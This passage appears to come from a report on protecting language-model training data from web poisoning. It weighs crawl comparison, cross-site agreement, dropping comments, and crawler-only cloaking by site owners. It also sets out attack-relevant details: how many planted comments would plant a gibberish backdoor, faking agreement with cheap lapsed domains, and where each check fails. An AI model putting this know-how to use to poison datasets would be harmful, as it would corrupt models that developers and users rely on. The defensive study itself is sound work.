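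The shortened identifiers also have a small weakness. As with MD5, an attacker who writes both versions of a text could make their identifiers match and later swap one for the other. Finding a match would take about 2^64 attempts, which a well-funded organisation could probably manage. Storing the full SHA-256 hash would remove this weakness and add about 2 gigabytes to the index.

Approximate matching helps less than the table suggests. Accepting documents with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 would raise the share of web pages recovered from 5 to 9 per cent, and of PDFs from 8 to 25 per cent. But an attacker could still insert a passage about a quarter as long as the original document. A quarter of the dataset's tokens are in documents of at least 131,072 tokens, where such a passage could exceed 30,000 tokens.

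The comparison also ignores capitalisation, punctuation and accents, and it normalises numbers. If every number is replaced with the same symbol, two versions of a page that differ only in a medicine's dose, 5 milligrams in one and 50 in the other, would count as identical. Such normalisation is sensible for finding duplicates but dangerous in an integrity check.

### Comparing one crawl with the last

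A laboratory that crawls the web itself has no maintainer's hash to check. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original version and no curator who reviews changes. The size of a change is also a weak sign of poisoning, since an honest owner may rewrite a whole page overnight.

The closest substitute for these checks is to compare a page with an earlier crawl of it. Graf and colleagues suggest doing this across successive snapshots and treating pages with new user-written content as riskier, but they did not test the idea. The history of the German university crawls gives some indication of the resources this would take.

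Suppose a laboratory accepted a text only if an earlier crawl had found an identical one. In the German crawl of June 2025, 40.5 per cent of the tokens from web pages and 8.3 per cent of those from PDFs were in texts that no earlier crawl had recorded. The rule would therefore be tolerable for PDFs but would discard two-fifths of the web text, including everything published since the last crawl, and new material is one of the main reasons to crawl again.

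These figures are too high because they include some old texts. Each crawl reached only about half of the university web, so earlier crawls had missed some of the texts counted as new. An old text also counted as new if its date had changed.

The rule works against short-lived changes. An attacker who edits a page just before the crawler visits, as in frontrunning poisoning, would have to keep the edit in place until the next visit. For a page that Common Crawl revisits in every snapshot, that gives a moderator about a month to notice it. But someone who owns the domain can leave the text up until the second crawl, after which it will pass.

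A laboratory could reduce the loss by comparing passages instead of whole pages, keeping the sentences that appear in both versions and holding back new ones until the next crawl. A long article with one new paragraph would then lose only that paragraph. A laboratory could test this method on the dated versions in *RefinedGAW*, though *RefinedGAW* leaves the study of how the pages changed to future work.

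A laboratory may not need to wait for the next monthly crawl. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, ran the same searches daily for nine days to study which sites AI search engines cite. He used checksums to see whether the cited pages changed and found them largely stable. A laboratory that fetched each page twice, a week apart, might therefore see few harmless changes and still catch edits that moderators remove within days. His pages came from searches about three kinds of consumer product, so other parts of the web may change faster.

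### Do several sites agree?

Carlini and colleagues suggest another approach for data without a trusted original. A developer would accept an item (their example is an image with its caption) only if it appeared on many different websites, so an attacker would have to control many similar sites instead of one. The researchers leave the details to future work because the right rule depends on how a developer processes the data.

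For ordinary text, the rule would discard most documents. In the German dataset, 88 per cent of the German documents had no near-copy in three other large German collections. Even some of the matches were not independent, since about 6 per cent of the dataset's German web pages had the same URL in one of the other collections. The three collections cover only part of the web, so the true overlap must be higher, but most pages exist in only one place.

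An attacker can also fake agreement between sites cheaply. Ten lapsed domains at ordinary prices cost $100 to $200, and the attacker can put the same article on all of them. A laboratory would have to work out which sites are independent, and redacted registration records make that difficult.

Standard processing also removes the evidence that copies of a text agree. Dataset builders delete duplicates because repeated text wastes training time, and Falcon RefinedWeb was deduplicated very strictly. Anyone who wants to use agreement as a sign of trust has to count the copies before deleting them.

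A more promising version would compare claims instead of wording. If one page says that a bridge opened in 1932 and twenty unrelated pages say 1937, software could flag the page that disagrees. This could help against false facts but would do little against a backdoor, because a page that pairs a trigger phrase with gibberish contains no claim that other sites could contradict.

### Comments on other people's pages

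The check for agreement fails badly when an attacker can write on many unrelated sites at once. In their July 2026 simulation of planted comments, Graf and colleagues assumed an attacker who does this with automated software.

To estimate how many comments would end up in a training set, the team took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and searched them for comment sections. It replaced existing comments in its own copies with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real websites. It then ran the pages through the software that the builders of Dolma 3 used.

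| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15 per cent, but multiplying the stages together gives 0.13 per cent, the same figure as in its results.

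That percentage overstates the difficulty of the attack because it covers attempts on randomly chosen pages, nearly all of which have no comment section. Attackers would skip those. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the training set is 71.9 per cent of 5.5 per cent, or about 4 per cent. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor in their experiments with 250 documents. To get that many into the data, an attacker would need about 6,300 comments instead of 190,000 attempts. Targeting only English-language pages would reduce the number further.

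The team may have overestimated how many pages an attacker could use. It counted every page with comments, but some sites require an account, block automated posts or delete spam before a crawler returns. The team did manage to post without logging in on its own test copies of WordPress, which runs 85 per cent of the pages with comments, but it used the default settings. The comments may also be too short. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each, so 250 comments of 37 words may not be enough.

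Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13 per cent with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison holds only if the attacker tries to comment on every page in the crawl. A realistic campaign would target far fewer pages, but it wouldn't need to target them all to succeed.

The checks in the previous sections do little to stop this attack. The site's owner doesn't change, so its registration date and DNS records stay the same, and the hashes of a stored copy will match because the comment was already there when the copy was made. Checking for agreement between sites would make matters worse, because if an attacker posts the same claim under thousands of unrelated articles, a program that counts independent sources will treat it as well supported.

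A hash does help in one case, when the maintainer recorded a page's text before the attacker commented on it. A user who re-fetches the page will then get either a mismatch or, if the extractor drops comments, the original text.

Dropping comments is probably the simplest defence for a fresh crawl too. Graf and colleagues propose it, and existing software can do it. *RefinedGAW*'s builders set their extraction software, Trafilatura, to leave comments out. Dolma 3's builders used Resiliparse, which kept most of the planted comments in the test. Dropping comments loses some useful discussion, and the software has to recognise a comment section to remove it. Graf and colleagues did not measure how much poison would get past such a setting.

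The way a page loads can also block an attack by accident. The same team examined online advertisements, which likewise let outsiders place text on other people's pages. Scripts usually insert these adverts after the page opens. Common Crawl stores pages without running scripts, so it doesn't capture text inserted this way, but a crawler that runs scripts would.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it, which removes some kinds of poison better than others. In one team's tests, rewriting eliminated the signal from gibberish attacks and from attacks that make a model repeat its instructions. About two-thirds of the planted claims in favour of a company survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

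### When the site owner takes part

The Poison Fountain campaign of January 2026 called on site owners to feed poisoned text to AI crawlers from their own websites. An owner who joins such a campaign has held the domain throughout and has a valid certificate, so checks for a domain takeover will not detect the poisoning.

If the owner alters existing pages, comparing them with an earlier crawl could reveal the change. This would not work for new pages, which have no earlier version, or once the poisoned text had stayed online for two crawls.

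A site owner who doesn't want to put off human visitors has a reason to show the poisoned text only to crawlers. Fetching a sample of pages both as a crawler and as an ordinary browser could reveal this, whether or not the domain has changed hands. This check fails if the owner serves the same text to everybody but puts it where people are unlikely to look, such as on a page that no menu links to.

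Searching for repeated text could catch the campaign if hundreds of sites serve the same poisoned documents, and ordinary deduplication will reduce the copies to one. But if each site serves newly generated text, the laboratory has to judge the text by its content, and subtle errors in otherwise sensible writing are hard to spot at that scale.
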